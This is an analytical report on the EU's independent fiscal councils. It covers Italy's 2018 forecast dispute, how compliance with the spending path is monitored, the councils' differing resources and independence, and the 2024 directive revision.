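To reach 1.5% growth in 2019, Italy's economy had to grow by about 0.5% in every quarter, which it had not managed since the end of the 1990s. The baseline of 0.9% required only 0.3% a quarter. The minimum income and the new public investment would probably not have much effect until later in the year, which made 1.5% even harder to reach. Investors had also reacted badly to the deficit plans. In testimony to parliament, the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated that the recent rise in Italy's borrowing rates, relative to other EU countries, would cost €17 billion or more between 2018 and 2021.

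The government kept its forecast. It argued that the discussion should be about the effect of the budget measures, not about how far its forecast was from others based on "partial or obsolete information". The Parliamentary Budget Office replied publicly that its panel had used information the ministry supplied after publishing its plans. That reply seems sufficient, since all the panel's forecasters had also found a smaller effect from the measures than the ministry had.

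The government had a better defence on the deficit. The Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance explained in its revised *Draft Budgetary Plan 2019* (November 2018) that it had costed the measures using the baseline forecast and had not counted the extra tax revenue from faster growth. If so, the 0.25% effect in the illustration would not apply directly to Italy's 2.4%. The optimistic growth forecast still lowered the projected debt ratio, because the same debt is a smaller share of a larger GDP. Under the PBO's own forecast, the closest of the four to the ministry's, debt in 2021 would be one percentage point of GDP higher.

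The Commission wrote to Rome on 18 October, received a reply on 22 October, and then asked for a revised budget plan, which it had never asked of any government. It cited the missing endorsement, but its main complaint was the size of the planned deficit. Adjusted for the economic cycle and one-off items, Italy's budget balance would worsen by 0.8% of GDP, although EU governments, including Italy's, had agreed that it should improve by 0.6%. With a gap of 1.4% of GDP, the Commission would probably have rejected the plan even if the forecast had been endorsed.

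The November plan still had growth of 1.5% and a deficit of 2.4%. By then the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2018 showed no growth, which the ministry called a small downside risk to its forecast for that year. Tria explained the government's reasons to the parliamentary budget committees under the comply-or-explain procedure in Italian law.

Later that month the Commission concluded that Italy's debt justified an excessive deficit procedure. In December the government gave way. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Italy Country note, January 2019* (2019) reports that the government cut its growth forecast for 2019 from 1.5% to 1.0% and its deficit target from 2.4% to 2.0%. The PBO judged the new forecast for 2019 plausible, and the Commission did not recommend opening the procedure. The improvement promised for 2020 and 2021 depended on large VAT rises that the government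 intended to cancel.

The PBO was right about the direction of the economy, and the government ended up with a forecast much nearer to the panel's. But the government had ignored the refusal for two months and moved only when it faced an EU procedure as well as nervous bond markets. The refusal may have made the Commission's case easier to argue in Italy, though the sequence of events can't show by how much.

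### Before parliament votes

Once the draft budget is out, a council can examine the spending and revenue figures as well as the growth forecast. About half of councils endorse or assess these budget forecasts before parliament adopts the budget, according to the European Commission, though most have no full budget forecast of their own to compare them with. Only a few estimate the cost of individual measures. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council has its own forecast, but it assesses the government's only after parliament has adopted the budget.

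The Italian case shows that an earlier check can catch a doubtful forecast. The autumn plan assumed that public investment would rise by 16% in 2019. Investment had shrunk between 2010 and 2017, and the ministry now expected it to fall by another 2.2% in 2018, although in April it had forecast a rise of 2.5%. A council can question such a figure by comparing it with this record, without an elaborate model.

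The council also checks whether the plan follows the fiscal rules. In its October testimony, the Parliamentary Budget Office compared the planned worsening of 0.8% of GDP with the required improvement of 0.6% and found a significant deviation. Before the Commission acted, the office warned Parliament that the Commission might class the breach as "particularly serious", which is the legal condition for sending a budget plan back.

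Members of parliament hear such warnings more often in some countries than in others. About a third of councils appeared before parliament at least four times in 2024, but a quarter received no invitation.

### Checking what happened

By 30 April each government reports to Brussels on how it has followed its net expenditure path, the agreed yearly ceiling on spending growth. The council can now compare the budget with what the government spent. Councils' most common task is checking afterwards whether the government complied with national rules. By late 2025 every EU state except Poland had a council with a mandate to do this, and Poland's council was due to open in January 2026.

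A government may ask its council to assess compliance with the EU path, but it doesn't have to. In the network's summer 2026 survey, 12 councils had received such a request, and another eight had made the assessment without one.

Spending can exceed the ceiling even when ministers keep their word, because the ceiling is in euros and unexpected inflation can raise wages and prices. In 2025 spending grew faster than planned in 15 of the 27 member states. Bulgaria, Croatia and Hungary had large overshoots in both inflation and spending, which fits this explanation. But in Sweden inflation was 3.5 percentage points higher than planned and spending still grew more slowly than the plan allowed. The Cypriot council traced its country's overshoot to particular decisions, including a solar subsidy scheme.

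Austria's council divides the errors in its own budget forecasts into four parts: surprises in the economy, revisions to past data, new government measures, and a remainder that it regards as the fundamental error. Without a similar breakdown, a council may blame a government for the effects of a recession or excuse it for overspending.

### Illustration: one point too much spending

The Commission keeps a control account for each state, recording a debit when net spending is above the agreed path and a credit when it is below. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (2024) requires the Commission to write a report, the first step towards an excessive deficit procedure, if the deviation exceeds 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% cumulatively. This applies only if government debt is above 60% of GDP and the deficit is above 0.5%.

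Suppose net spending is worth 45% of GDP and grows by 4% when the agreed rate was 3%. The overshoot is

45% × (4% − 3%) = 0.45% of GDP.

For example, the government of a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion spends €450 billion in the base year. It is allowed to spend €463.5 billion the next year but spends €468 billion, exceeding the path by €4.5 billion, or 0.45% of GDP. This is above the yearly threshold of 0.3% and below the cumulative threshold of 0.6%. Because exceeding either threshold is enough, the Commission must write its report if the country has debt of 70% of GDP and a deficit of 2%. The same overshoot triggers nothing if debt is only 55%.

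The cumulative threshold catches a government that overspends by a little each year. If spending grows by 3.5% instead of 3% for three years in a row, the excess each year is roughly 0.225% of GDP, which is below the yearly threshold, but the total after three years is about 0.675%.

A report does not decide the outcome, because the Commission must weigh other relevant factors, which can include higher defence investment. A separate clause, which 18 states had activated by summer 2026, lets them exceed the path within limits to fund defence. If the extra €4.5 billion went on defence and stayed within those limits, it would not count as a breach.

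Many councils estimate the balance of the account, though they do not keep it. Of the 30 councils in the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' survey, 12 estimated that their country was in credit for 2025, five that it was roughly neutral, and 12 that it was in debit. Six of those debits were beyond the permitted margin. For 2026, the number beyond the margin rose to eight.

### Starting, following and ending a correction

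The national correction mechanism obliges a government to act after a significant breach of its own fiscal rule, and is separate from the Commission's account. A council's opinion matters at several points in the process. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council, for instance, assesses the circumstances and recommends when to start corrective measures, whether to extend them and when to end them.

Suppose the €4.5 billion overshoot also breaks a national spending rule. In May the council publishes its finding that the breach is significant and that no exceptional event excuses it. The government promises to save €2.5 billion in the next budget and €2 billion in the one after. The council has to judge whether the savings are real, because a ministry can meet the first target by paying a December bill in January. A year later it compares the promised €2.5 billion with the accounts. If the government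 saved only €1 billion, the council can say that the correction is off course and recommend a longer or stronger one. It should recommend ending the correction only when spending is back within the rule.

A government can respond to its council without doing enough. Slovenia's council called for measures to bring the public finances back in line with the country's medium-term plan. The government introduced several temporary measures to raise revenue in 2026, but they were too small to return net spending to the planned path.

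The legal vocabulary is also out of date. The 2013 regulation still requires councils to look for a significant deviation from the medium-term objective, which the 2024 reform replaced with the net expenditure path. In October 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sought to align the regulation with the reform. A final compromise text went to the member states' ambassadors for confirmation on 24 June 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026).

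### Late figures, short deadlines and governments that carry on

All of this depends on the ministry sending usable figures in time. In summer 2026, 15 of 27 councils reported some concern about access to data, and eight of them were highly concerned. Eight of the 31 councils asked about their government's April report rated its information on the spending path as poor. The Czech council had to ask the finance ministry how it had calculated a published figure. Luxembourg's ministry had not updated its 2026 figures. Hungary produced no April report after its change of government, and Spain had neither an approved budget nor a draft budgetary plan for 2026. Spain's council answered "don't know" when the network asked whether the government's short-term forecasts were plausible.

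Even complete figures can reach a council too late for its assessment to have much effect on the budget. In 2018 the Italian ministry published its forecast with the new measures on 4 October. The PBO refused to endorse it on 13 October, two days before the draft plan was due in Brussels. Even a willing government could hardly have rebuilt its budget in that time. An earlier draft would help, but ministers often settle the main measures late, and a council can't judge their effect before then.

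A forecast that was reasonable when the ministry wrote it can also go out of date. War with Iran broke out on 28 February 2026, and energy prices jumped while some governments were finishing their spring forecasts. Only 54% of councils that summer found their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, down from 78% in December. The French and Polish councils were among those that linked the problem to the war.

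In the latest round, the governments of Cyprus, Latvia and Portugal accepted their councils' assessments, and Slovakia's at least gave a formal reply. The Austrian government took more than two months to respond officially in 2024, and its response attracted no meaningful press coverage. Germany's advisory board reports to the Stability Council, whose members include federal and state ministers. The board expects the deficit to exceed 3% of GDP with or without the defence exemption, but the ministers have said nothing about this forecast.

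## Why the councils differ in form, money, staff and independence

EU law sets much the same requirements for Germany and Spain, but Germany's advisory board has less than one full-time employee, while Spain's AIReF has 67. In December 2025, the European Commission reviewed every council except Poland's new one, describing them as they stood that October. The councils supplied most of the information themselves, so whether something was reported as a problem depends partly on what each council expects.

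### Alone, inside another institution, or split in two

A stand-alone council has its own board, staff and name. Slovakia's Council for Budget Responsibility, with three board members and 28 staff, is one of the better-funded examples. Journalists can tell who is speaking when such a council publishes something, and no host institution decides whom it hires. But it has to build its own reputation and pay for its own offices, accountants and computers, though more than half of councils get some help in kind. Croatia's council relied on parliament's administrative office until October 2024 and now buys those services from private firms.

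Finland, France and Lithuania placed their councils inside the national audit office. A new council can use the office's expertise and reputation, and its budget has some protection. The Finnish parliament, for instance, sets the audit office's funding directly, without going through the finance ministry. But the public may not notice that a fiscal council exists. In France, the president of the Court of Auditors chairs the High Council and appoints four of its other ten members, and some of the High Council's economists also work part-time for the Court. The High Council is funded from the Court's general budget and finds it difficult to say how much it receives.

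Councils hosted by other institutions have different dependencies. Estonia's central bank employs all three of the fiscal council's economists and approves the council's budget, and the bank's supervisory board appoints the council's members. This limits the finance ministry's influence, but the council is hardly independent of the bank.

Hungary's council can do much more than criticise, and its members have unusually close ties to other parts of the state. According to the European Commission's fact sheets, parliament can adopt the budget only with the council's permission, and the budget must normally reduce the national debt to get it. The heads of the central bank and the audit office are automatically two of the council's three members, and the president of the republic appoints the chair without any nomination procedure. A secretariat of about four people draws on some 35 experts from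 the two host institutions.

Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia kept their old forecasting institutes and left the monitoring of fiscal rules to a second body, so they did not have to build another forecasting team. However, Horvath (2018) argues in *EU Independent Fiscal Institutions* that dividing the work needlessly hinders the flow of information. Slovenia's two bodies have a written agreement that gives the monitor early access to forecast data, which should reduce this problem.

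The public can also lose track of which body is the watchdog. In the Netherlands, the CPB has 149 staff, including seven communications specialists, while the Council of State, which monitors the fiscal rules, has two people working on this and gave no interviews about it in 2024.

Belgium splits the work between two bodies, and the arrangement has worked badly. The Federal Planning Bureau, which makes the forecast, estimates that 48 of its staff work on fiscal-council tasks. The monitoring section of the High Council of Finance has the equivalent of two full-time employees, three part-timers who also work for the finance ministry's study department. A royal decree of 2018 provided for ten, five of them from the regions and language communities. But a region or community can propose a member only after signing a cooperation agreement with the federal government, and none has signed. The section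 has also tried to find out the size of its own budget, without success. Its main task is to check whether the levels of government keep to their shared budget agreements, but those governments have not concluded one since 2014.

### What the budget and staff figures count

The councils' reported budgets for 2024 ranged from €100,000 in Luxembourg to about €11 million in Spain. The median was around €900,000, excluding three councils that could not identify a budget of their own. Staff ranged from 0.9 full-time equivalents in Germany to 67 in Spain, with a median of 6.5. The middle half of the councils had between 4 and 20. Only about two-thirds of a typical council's staff are economists or lawyers, and the median council has four of them.

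The largest old institutes fall outside these ranges because they often report staff and budgets for all their work. Luxembourg's statistical office, STATEC, reported 177 staff and a budget of €37 million, though fiscal forecasting is a small part of its work. Denmark's Economic Councils have 28.6 staff but estimate that the equivalent of one person works on fiscal-council tasks.

Some budgets are too low for a different reason. The smallest three are those of Luxembourg's National Council of Public Finances (€100,000), Estonia's council (€113,000) and Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council (€125,700), and all three leave out salaries, which the finance ministry or the central bank pays. If each of Luxembourg's 2.5 economists cost the ministry €100,000 a year, the council would really cost

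€100,000 + 2.5 × €100,000 = €350,000.

Germany's €150,000 is therefore probably the real minimum, though it too leaves out something, namely the research institutes that endorse the government's economic forecast.

Elsewhere the budget overstates a council's resources because it covers unfilled posts. Romania's council has 20 posts but only 6.5 staff. It blames its pay scale, which follows the finance ministry's, and wants its experts to be paid as much as senior experts at the Court of Auditors. Croatia's council may hire only civil servants, on civil-service pay, and spent less than half of its €857,000 budget. A larger budget would not help either council much unless the pay rules also changed.

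Staff numbers limit what a council can attempt. Slightly more than half of councils study whether the public finances are sustainable in the long run, and almost all of those that do no work on this are small. Small councils also rarely employ anyone to deal with the press, while the CPB's communications team is larger than the median council.

### The safeguards, one by one

About half of the councils have an explicit legal ban on taking instructions. Another third have only a more general statement in law that they are independent. The 2013 regulation required euro states to guarantee freedom from instructions in national law, so one might expect most of them to have an explicit ban. Slovakia created its council through a constitutional act that contains no such ban, although the country's central bank has one.

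A ban on instructions would not stop every kind of pressure. In 2018 Danish politicians decided to move a large part of the Economic Councils' secretariat to Horsens, in Jutland. The economists who lead the Councils report that this significantly weakened their independence and their ability to work. They also report that they have never taken instructions on their analysis, so a ban would have made no difference.

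Most councils have an appointment procedure set out in law, and almost all have written rules on their leaders' qualifications. But the finance ministry often strongly influences nominations. In Malta the finance minister appoints all three members after consulting the opposition. In Italy it is harder for one side to control the choice, because the budget committees of both houses of parliament must agree on a list of ten candidates by a two-thirds majority. The presidents of the two houses then pick three members from the list.

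Requiring a large majority to appoint council members risks delaying appointments. Slovenia requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, which may be one reason why its new council had no members until March 2017.

The European Commission names only Malta, Latvia and Portugal as having laws meant to keep their councils' funding stable. Malta's law has linked its council's budget to inflation since 2015, when the budget was €250,000. By 2024 it had reached €300,000, but the council spent €319,000 and covered the difference from savings. Wages can rise faster than prices, so an inflation-linked budget may still pay for fewer economists each year. In Denmark, the Economic Councils' budget is required to fall by 2% a year in real terms, which would leave about 82% of it after ten years, though in 2025 the government granted an extra €240,000 a year.

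Around three-quarters of councils have a legal right to the information they need, and most of the rest have a formal agreement. A legal right is less useful when the data are poorly kept. Cyprus has both a law and written agreements, but many of its ministries keep their figures on paper or in incompatible systems, so the council's four staff have to extract them by hand. Sweden's council has no legal right to information, but it gets what it needs in meetings with the finance ministry and reports no problems so far.

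France is the only member state whose fiscal council lacks the freedom to publish. Its High Council may give opinions only on a fixed list of budget laws, so if the public finances deteriorate between two of those laws, it has to wait for the next one before giving an opinion.

Parliaments are less dependable. Only a few have a legal duty to hear their council, and half of the councils answered no parliamentary questions in 2024. The Czech council has one of the stronger positions because its chair may attend government meetings as an adviser and must be allowed to speak. Malta's public accounts committee can summon the chair of the Maltese council, but last did so in 2017.

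About two-thirds of councils have never had an independent evaluation. Lithuania's is among the exceptions, because the law requires regular reviews, and the OECD carried one out in 2019. Lithuanian law also explicitly forbids giving the council instructions and grants it a right to information. Despite these safeguards, the council cannot refuse to endorse the government's forecast, as Italy's did in 2018. If it objects, it and the finance ministry must negotiate until they agree.

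Slovakia's council is one member of a committee that votes on forecasts. The finance ministry chairs the committee, which decides by simple majority and can endorse a forecast that the council votes against. The individual votes are public.

### Spain, Germany and Luxembourg compared

| | Spain: AIReF | Germany: Advisory Board | Luxembourg: National Council of Public Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2024 | €11.2 million | €150,000 | €100,000, without salaries |
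| Staff | 67 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Leadership | One president, six years, not renewable | Nine members, mostly five years, renewable | Seven members, four years, renewable |
| Explicit ban on instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Basis for access to data | Law | Rules of procedure | Agreement with the finance ministry |
| Outside evaluation | Latest in 2024 | Never | Never |

Spain's fiscal authority, AIReF, gets 94% of its revenue from a fee it charges the public administrations it supervises, so it does not have to ask for most of its money each year. Because Spain's government is decentralised, much of AIReF's work is assessing the budgets of the autonomous regions and some local authorities, in addition to the central budget. Every three years it also judges whether pension spending is within a legal limit. The government needs an absolute majority in parliament to appoint AIReF's president or,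 failing that, a simple majority in a second vote in the Senate.

The finance ministry still has a good deal of influence over AIReF. It approves AIReF's list of posts, and AIReF recruits mostly from the civil service. A decade after its lawsuit over access to information, AIReF still had no data agreement with the finance or economy ministry, though it had proposed one. In 2024 it received too little information to judge the whole of Spain's seven-year budget plan and could endorse the growth forecasts only for 2025 and 2026. Its president must appear before parliament at least twice a year, but parliament did not call her in 2023 or 2024.

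Germany's board has the equivalent of three-quarters of a full-time economist and a few hours a week of administrative help. In 2024 it spent €170,000 against a budget of €150,000 and covered the difference by delaying invoices. Its budget is due to rise temporarily to €210,000 in 2026 and then settle at €180,000. The Stability Council, the body of ministers that the board advises, runs the board's website. In autumn 2024 the board received no budget projection to assess, and when it commented on Germany's fiscal rules, the Stability Council considered this outside the board's mandate.

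Germany has a reasonable case for a small board, because the central bank, the German Council of Economic Experts and a group of research institutes all publish forecasts that the board can compare with the government's. But none of them has the board's task of monitoring the general government's balanced-budget rule. A staff of 0.9 is very little for checking a state with 16 regional governments, and the board says it needs more.

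On paper, Luxembourg's council looks at least as dependent. All its economists are on secondment from the finance ministry, whose budget the council is supposed to check, and they work in offices the ministry provides. The board is more independent than the staff, because the government proposes only two of its seven members. Parliament proposes two more, and the audit office, the employers and the employees propose one each.

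If the finance ministry rejects one of the council's main recommendations on the fiscal rules, a written agreement requires it to explain why within two months, and it does reply. The council has also published four assessments of long-term sustainability, which the law does not require. In late 2025 the council reported that it had had no problems with data for two years, though the ministry later failed to update its 2026 figures.

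AIReF, the best-funded of the three, had the most to complain about in its dealings with the government, perhaps partly because it asks for more. Its 67 staff request detailed figures from many ministries and regions, any of which may refuse. A council with 2.5 staff can work for years without requesting anything a ministry would object to providing.

### What the indices capture and what they miss

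Four measures quantify these differences. The European Commission's scope index, which runs up to 100, covers a council's tasks and gives more weight to those it pursues intensively and on a firm legal basis. The Commission warns that the index does not measure independence, efficiency or influence on policy. A council that lacked independence could therefore score well if it had enough tasks. The Dutch Council of State has only one main task because the CPB does the rest, so a low score would reflect this division of labour, not the quality of its work.

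Horvath wanted to know which councils were in a position to scrutinise a government effectively. Using surveys that 20 councils answered in 2015, he scored each from 0 to 1, relative to the others, on seven dimensions. Four are the breadth of its mandate, money per task, staff per task and access to information. The remaining three are public awareness, the government's responses and contact with parliament. He counted these for less because they depend more on the councils' own opinions:

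score = 0.75 × average of the first four + 0.25 × average of the last three.

A council with top marks on the first four would therefore score 0.75 even if the public, the government and parliament all ignored it.

Horvath also weighted tasks by how much work they take. Producing a forecast counts as 1, checking a fiscal rule as 0.6 and endorsing a forecast as 0.4. He divided each council's money and staff by its total to measure its resources relative to its workload. For access to information, he counted the areas in which a council complained, but a council that asks for little will have little to complain about. None of the seven dimensions covers who appoints the members or whether they may take instructions.

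Horvath built a second ranking from the councils' ratings of themselves against the OECD's principles for such bodies. The Dutch CPB, the Portuguese and Slovak councils, Slovenia's forecasting institute and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility were in the top third of both rankings. The councils of Luxembourg, Germany, Cyprus and Estonia were near the bottom of both. When he dropped the three more subjective dimensions, the German, French, Irish and Hungarian councils fell and the Austrian, Finnish and Lithuanian ones rose, but the broad groups stayed the same.

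Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, describe the worldwide dataset kept by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It covers the 54 councils operating at the end of 2024 and records many features as yes or no. They state that it describes legal arrangements, not how far governments respect them. Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, used it in December 2026 to report that 39% of EU councils have multi-year funding arrangements, 75% have enough staff for their tasks and 86% have access to information. The last figure is hard to reconcile with a survey from the summer of 2026, in which more than half of the councils had some concern about access to data. A yes-or-no entry cannot show that data arrived late or without an explanation.

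Lane also showed an index of council strength, which he credited to Alonso and colleagues and to calculations by the bank's staff. It gives each council a total score between 0 and 3, based on its tasks and instruments, its independence and accountability, and its communications. These headings match sections of the IMF dataset, so the index probably shares the dataset's bias towards what is written in law.

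The Netherlands comes first in this index and Germany last. Latvia, whose council has four staff and a budget of about €300,000, can rank well above Spain, which is in the middle, because money and staff are not among the three headings. Belgium comes third, although its monitor cannot officially do its main job. For countries with two councils in the dataset, the index takes the better score under each heading, so the Planning Bureau's strengths can hide the High Council's weaknesses.

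Horvath's surveys and the IMF's coding of laws both rank the Netherlands near the top and Germany near the bottom. The two sources are largely separate, so their agreement makes those rankings more credible. They are much less useful for ranking the countries in between, whose positions depend heavily on the choice of what to count.

### Testing four explanations

Country size explains rather little of the difference in staff numbers. Slovakia, Ireland and Finland each have between five and six million people, but their councils have 28, 6 and 6 staff. Size does seem to matter for the smallest states. In the seven with fewer than three million people, the councils that monitor the rules have between 2.5 and 7 staff. Staffing varies much more among the larger states, with 0.9 staff in Germany, 6.6 in France, 32 in Italy and 67 in Spain.

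Comparing councils by staff per head of population can mislead. A country has one budget to check whether it has half a million people or fifty million, so small countries will nearly always look generous. The result also depends on which staff are counted. Finland ranks first in the EU in Lane's comparison of staff per head, but the IMF figures behind that comparison probably include the whole audit office. Finland reported six people to the European Commission, which would give it only about 11 per 10 million inhabitants, fewer than Spain's 14.

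The size argument also extends to regional government, which can either enlarge a council or hold it back. Spain's regions give AIReF more budgets to check, and so a reason to be large. Belgium's regions and communities have left their monitor short of staff by not signing the agreements it needs. Germany's board is not large, despite the country's federal structure.

Older traditions explain the form of the councils, including the five split arrangements, better than they explain the councils' strength. A council does not gain resources just by being older. Sweden created its council in 2007, before any of the EU laws, but it has only five staff. The monitoring section of Belgium's High Council of Finance dates from 1989 but is among the weakest in the EU.

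Older bodies also tend to rely on custom where newer ones have written guarantees. Belgian law neither bans instructions to the Planning Bureau nor describes it as independent. Custom can work well while politicians respect it, but the Danish relocation shows that a council can do little when they don't.

International lenders could insist that a country have a fiscal council, and perhaps speed up its creation, but their crisis programmes did not reliably produce large councils. The evidence that the programmes helped comes from Spain, Ireland and Portugal, which all borrowed from international lenders and which the European Commission singles out as countries whose councils established themselves quickly. Greece, Latvia and Cyprus also borrowed from such lenders. From largest to smallest, the six countries' councils have 67, 17, 8, 6, 4 and 4 staff. Their median is 7, compared with 6.5 for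 the EU as a whole. Italy and Slovakia built large councils without a rescue programme.

Horvath describes Portugal's council as strongly rooted in a national consensus, and the Greek, Irish and Cypriot councils as having much weaker local roots. The law that created the Portuguese council dates from May 2011, the same month as the loan programme, so it is hard to say how much of it was the lenders' idea.

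The remaining explanation is that some governments deliberately did no more than the law required. This was easy because the law set no standards for staff numbers or budgets. The European Commission reports that some states thought the narrow mandate that EU law then prescribed was enough for their council, while others added to it. Germany fits this description. Its board says it needs more resources, but its permanent budget will rise by only €30,000.

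Yet a council can be weak without anyone having wanted it to be. Belgium's government wrote rules for a secretariat of ten but could not get the regions and communities to join in. Romania authorised 20 posts, but too few people would accept the salaries. A government that cared more might have solved either problem, but this kind of neglect is different from deliberately keeping a council small.

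Horvath found some support for the idea that local commitment matters. He asked councils to rate how far they had emerged from a local initiative, from 1 (imposed from outside) to 5. The average was 2.8, the lowest for any of his questions on the OECD's principles, and councils that gave higher ratings also tended to score better on his main index. He calls this evidence tentative because the sample was small. Causation could also run the other way, since a council with enough staff and a government that responds to it may come to see itself as a local initiative, wherever the idea came from.

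Even so, local commitment fits the cases better than size, age or lenders do. It would explain why Slovakia has nearly five times as many staff as Ireland, and why the EU's largest economy has its smallest secretariat. The 2024 revision introduced stricter minimum safeguards, which can oblige a reluctant government to write better rules but will not necessarily make it hire more economists.

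## The 2024 revision of the mandate and how states are applying it

On 29 April 2024 the Council of the European Union adopted Directive 2024/1265, *Council Directive amending Directive 2011/85/EU on requirements for budgetary frameworks* (2024). It rewrites much of the 2011 directive on national budget procedures and belongs to the same reform as the net expenditure path. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to write it into national law. The treaty article behind it lets the Council decide alone after consulting the European Parliament, so governments largely wrote the rules for the fiscal councils that monitor them. Parliament gave its opinion on 23 April 2024.

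### Article 8a and its safeguards

Most of the revision's provisions on fiscal councils are in a new Article 8a, printed in full in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265 of 29 April 2024 amending Directive 2011/85/EU* (2024). The article applies to all 27 member states, whereas the safeguards in the 2013 regulation covered only those that use the euro. Poland was the only state without a council, and its law setting one up took effect in January 2025. A state may have several councils, and a unit inside a larger institution qualifies if it has functional autonomy, so the Dutch and Finnish arrangements can stay.

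States must use "transparent procedures" to choose council members for their experience and competence in public finances, macroeconomics or budgetary management. The article does not specify who appoints the members, how long they serve or whether they can serve again. Malta's finance minister can presumably keep appointing all three members of the Maltese council, provided the procedure is transparent. Hungary's arrangement looks harder to defend, because the president of the republic appoints the chair without a nomination procedure.

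Article 8a bars a council from taking instructions from the budget authorities or any other public or private body. The European Commission says that states without such a ban in national law will have to add one, so a general statement that the council is independent is not enough. But Article 8a does not forbid ministers to give such instructions. Under the EU treaty's equivalent rule for the European Central Bank, governments also promise not to try to influence the bank.

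Councils must also be able to publish their assessments and opinions in good time. This requirement may change less in France than expected, because the government could argue that its High Council is already free to publish every opinion the law allows it to give.

The revised directive requires "adequate and stable resources", where the 2013 regulation asked only for adequate ones. Governments could copy Malta, which links its council's funding to inflation, Latvia, which requires enough money for a certain number of activities, or Portugal, which bans cuts except in exceptional circumstances that the government can justify. But the directive sets no minimum and no method for working out what is adequate, so a government could also promise its council a stable but very small budget, such as €100,000 a year. Denmark told the Commission that its Finance Act guarantees the Economic Councils'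 funding, but that act is the yearly budget, and the councils have been facing a real cut of 2% a year.

Councils must now have "adequate and timely" access to information, which responds to the common complaint about late data. The article gives a council no remedy if its ministry still sends the figures late.

The last safeguard is regular evaluation by independent outsiders. The EU's auditors listed four gaps in EU law in 2019, and this is the only one that Article 8a clearly fills. The article doesn't say how often reviews must happen, and Ireland and Lithuania have them every four to six years. Croatia and Romania can comply with all these safeguards while keeping the pay rules that leave their councils short of economists.

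### Five tasks and two months to answer

Each state must make sure that one of its councils performs each of these tasks:

- produce, assess or endorse the yearly and multi-year macroeconomic forecasts;
- monitor compliance with national fiscal rules, unless another independent body does it;
- carry out the work that the reformed Stability and Growth Pact assigns to councils, which for now depends on a request from the government;
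- assess whether the national budget framework is consistent, coherent and effective;
- take part in parliamentary hearings, if parliament invites it.

The first task is easier to meet than its equivalent in the 2013 regulation because it allows a council to "assess" the forecast, whereas the regulation requires an independent body to produce or endorse it. Euro states must still meet the stricter requirement, but in Sweden or Denmark it is enough for a council to comment on the ministry's forecast.

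The fourth task may prove the most useful addition, because it gives councils a reason to criticise the rules themselves. If Germany gives its advisory board this task, ministers can no longer object that such criticism is outside the board's mandate. Few councils did this work before 2024, and hardly any had reviewed their country's whole framework.

The fifth task changes little for the councils that most need it, because a parliament that never invited its council before the revision is still not required to.

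The revision also changed how forecasts are evaluated afterwards. Under the revised Article 4, a body other than the one that made the forecast must regularly evaluate both macroeconomic and budgetary forecasts, and the results must be public. If it finds a significant bias in the macroeconomic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the government has to act. The same bias in forecasts of revenue or spending does not trigger this duty. For example, a ministry could lower its planned deficit four years in a row by assuming better tax collection. The evaluator would report the bias, but the government would only have to take the finding into account "appropriately".

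Article 8a also brings "comply or explain" into EU law. A government that does not follow an assessment must publicly explain why within two months. This duty covers assessments under the first four tasks, but in most countries it had previously mattered only for the correction mechanism.

Two months is reasonable for a spring report on last year's accounts, but slow for an autumn forecast. Under this rule, Italy's government could have waited until 13 December 2018 to answer that October's refusal, less than three weeks before parliament had to adopt the budget. The article also sets no standard for the explanation, so a single paragraph of disagreement might be enough. The European Commission notes that a legal duty to respond does not guarantee a meaningful response.

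### What the Council took out

The Commission's proposal of April 2023 would have given councils considerably more to do.

| Task | Proposal of April 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic forecasts | Produce or endorse | Produce, assess or endorse |
| Budgetary forecasts | Produce or endorse | No role before the budget; independent evaluation afterwards |
| Debt sustainability | Produce or endorse the analysis | Absent |
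| Effect of policies on growth and sustainability | Produce or endorse the analysis | Absent |
| National fiscal rules | Monitor | Monitor, unless another body does |
| EU fiscal rules | Monitor | Mostly at the government's request |
| National budget framework | Review regularly | Assess |

The Commission argued that stronger national institutions would give countries more ownership of their fiscal rules, and the European Central Bank also supported a larger role for the councils. There was also a practical argument for a larger role, since endorsing the growth forecast does not catch optimism about tax revenue or the long-run path of debt.

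Critics doubted that the councils could handle the proposed workload. The four economists and lawyers at a typical council would have had to vet forecasts of growth, revenue and spending, a debt projection, and the government's claims about the effects of its reforms. Endorsing analysis that the council had no time to check would have been worse than giving no endorsement, because the council's reputation would have made the government's analysis seem more credible.

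This objection fairly describes the councils in 2023, but it is odd for governments to raise it, because they decide how many economists a council can hire. A state could keep its council small and then cite its size as a reason not to give it work.

Other critics feared technocracy, a concern that is stronger for some tasks than for others. Anyone can check a revenue forecast a year later against what the state collected. Assessing debt sustainability involves more judgement, including about how much risk a country should accept. Requiring a council to endorse the claimed benefits of a reform programme would have brought it even closer to approving policy. There was therefore a good democratic reason to drop the last two tasks, but hardly one to drop budgetary forecasts.

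The Council explains the reform briefly in the preamble, which describes it as "maintaining the advisory role" of the fiscal councils. The preamble adds that their work on forecasts should take account of established national practice, including when in the year they do it. It also says that states may have more than one council but should avoid dividing the monitoring among too many bodies.

### Why the role in multi-year plans waits until 2032

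The most important forecast in the new system is arguably the one behind the multi-year plan, because it helps to determine how fast spending may grow for four or five years. Suppose a government's net spending is €450 billion in an economy of €1,000 billion. As a rough rule, spending can grow as fast as sustainable output plus inflation without weakening the underlying budget. If the plan assumes sustainable growth of 1.5% a year when 1.0% would be right, then after four years the path allows spending that is about 2% too high:

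€450 billion × 2% = €9 billion, or 0.9% of GDP.

The government could stay on its path every year and still end up with this gap. A council that checked only compliance would find nothing wrong. The Commission also examines the plan's assumptions, but a council may know its country's economy better than the Commission does.

Governments may already ask their council for an opinion on these assumptions. Article 11 of the 2024 regulation on multi-year plans requires them to do so from 1 May 2032, but only if the council has "built up sufficient capacity". The directive's third task refers to the same article, so national law has to name a council for this task years before the government has to consult it.

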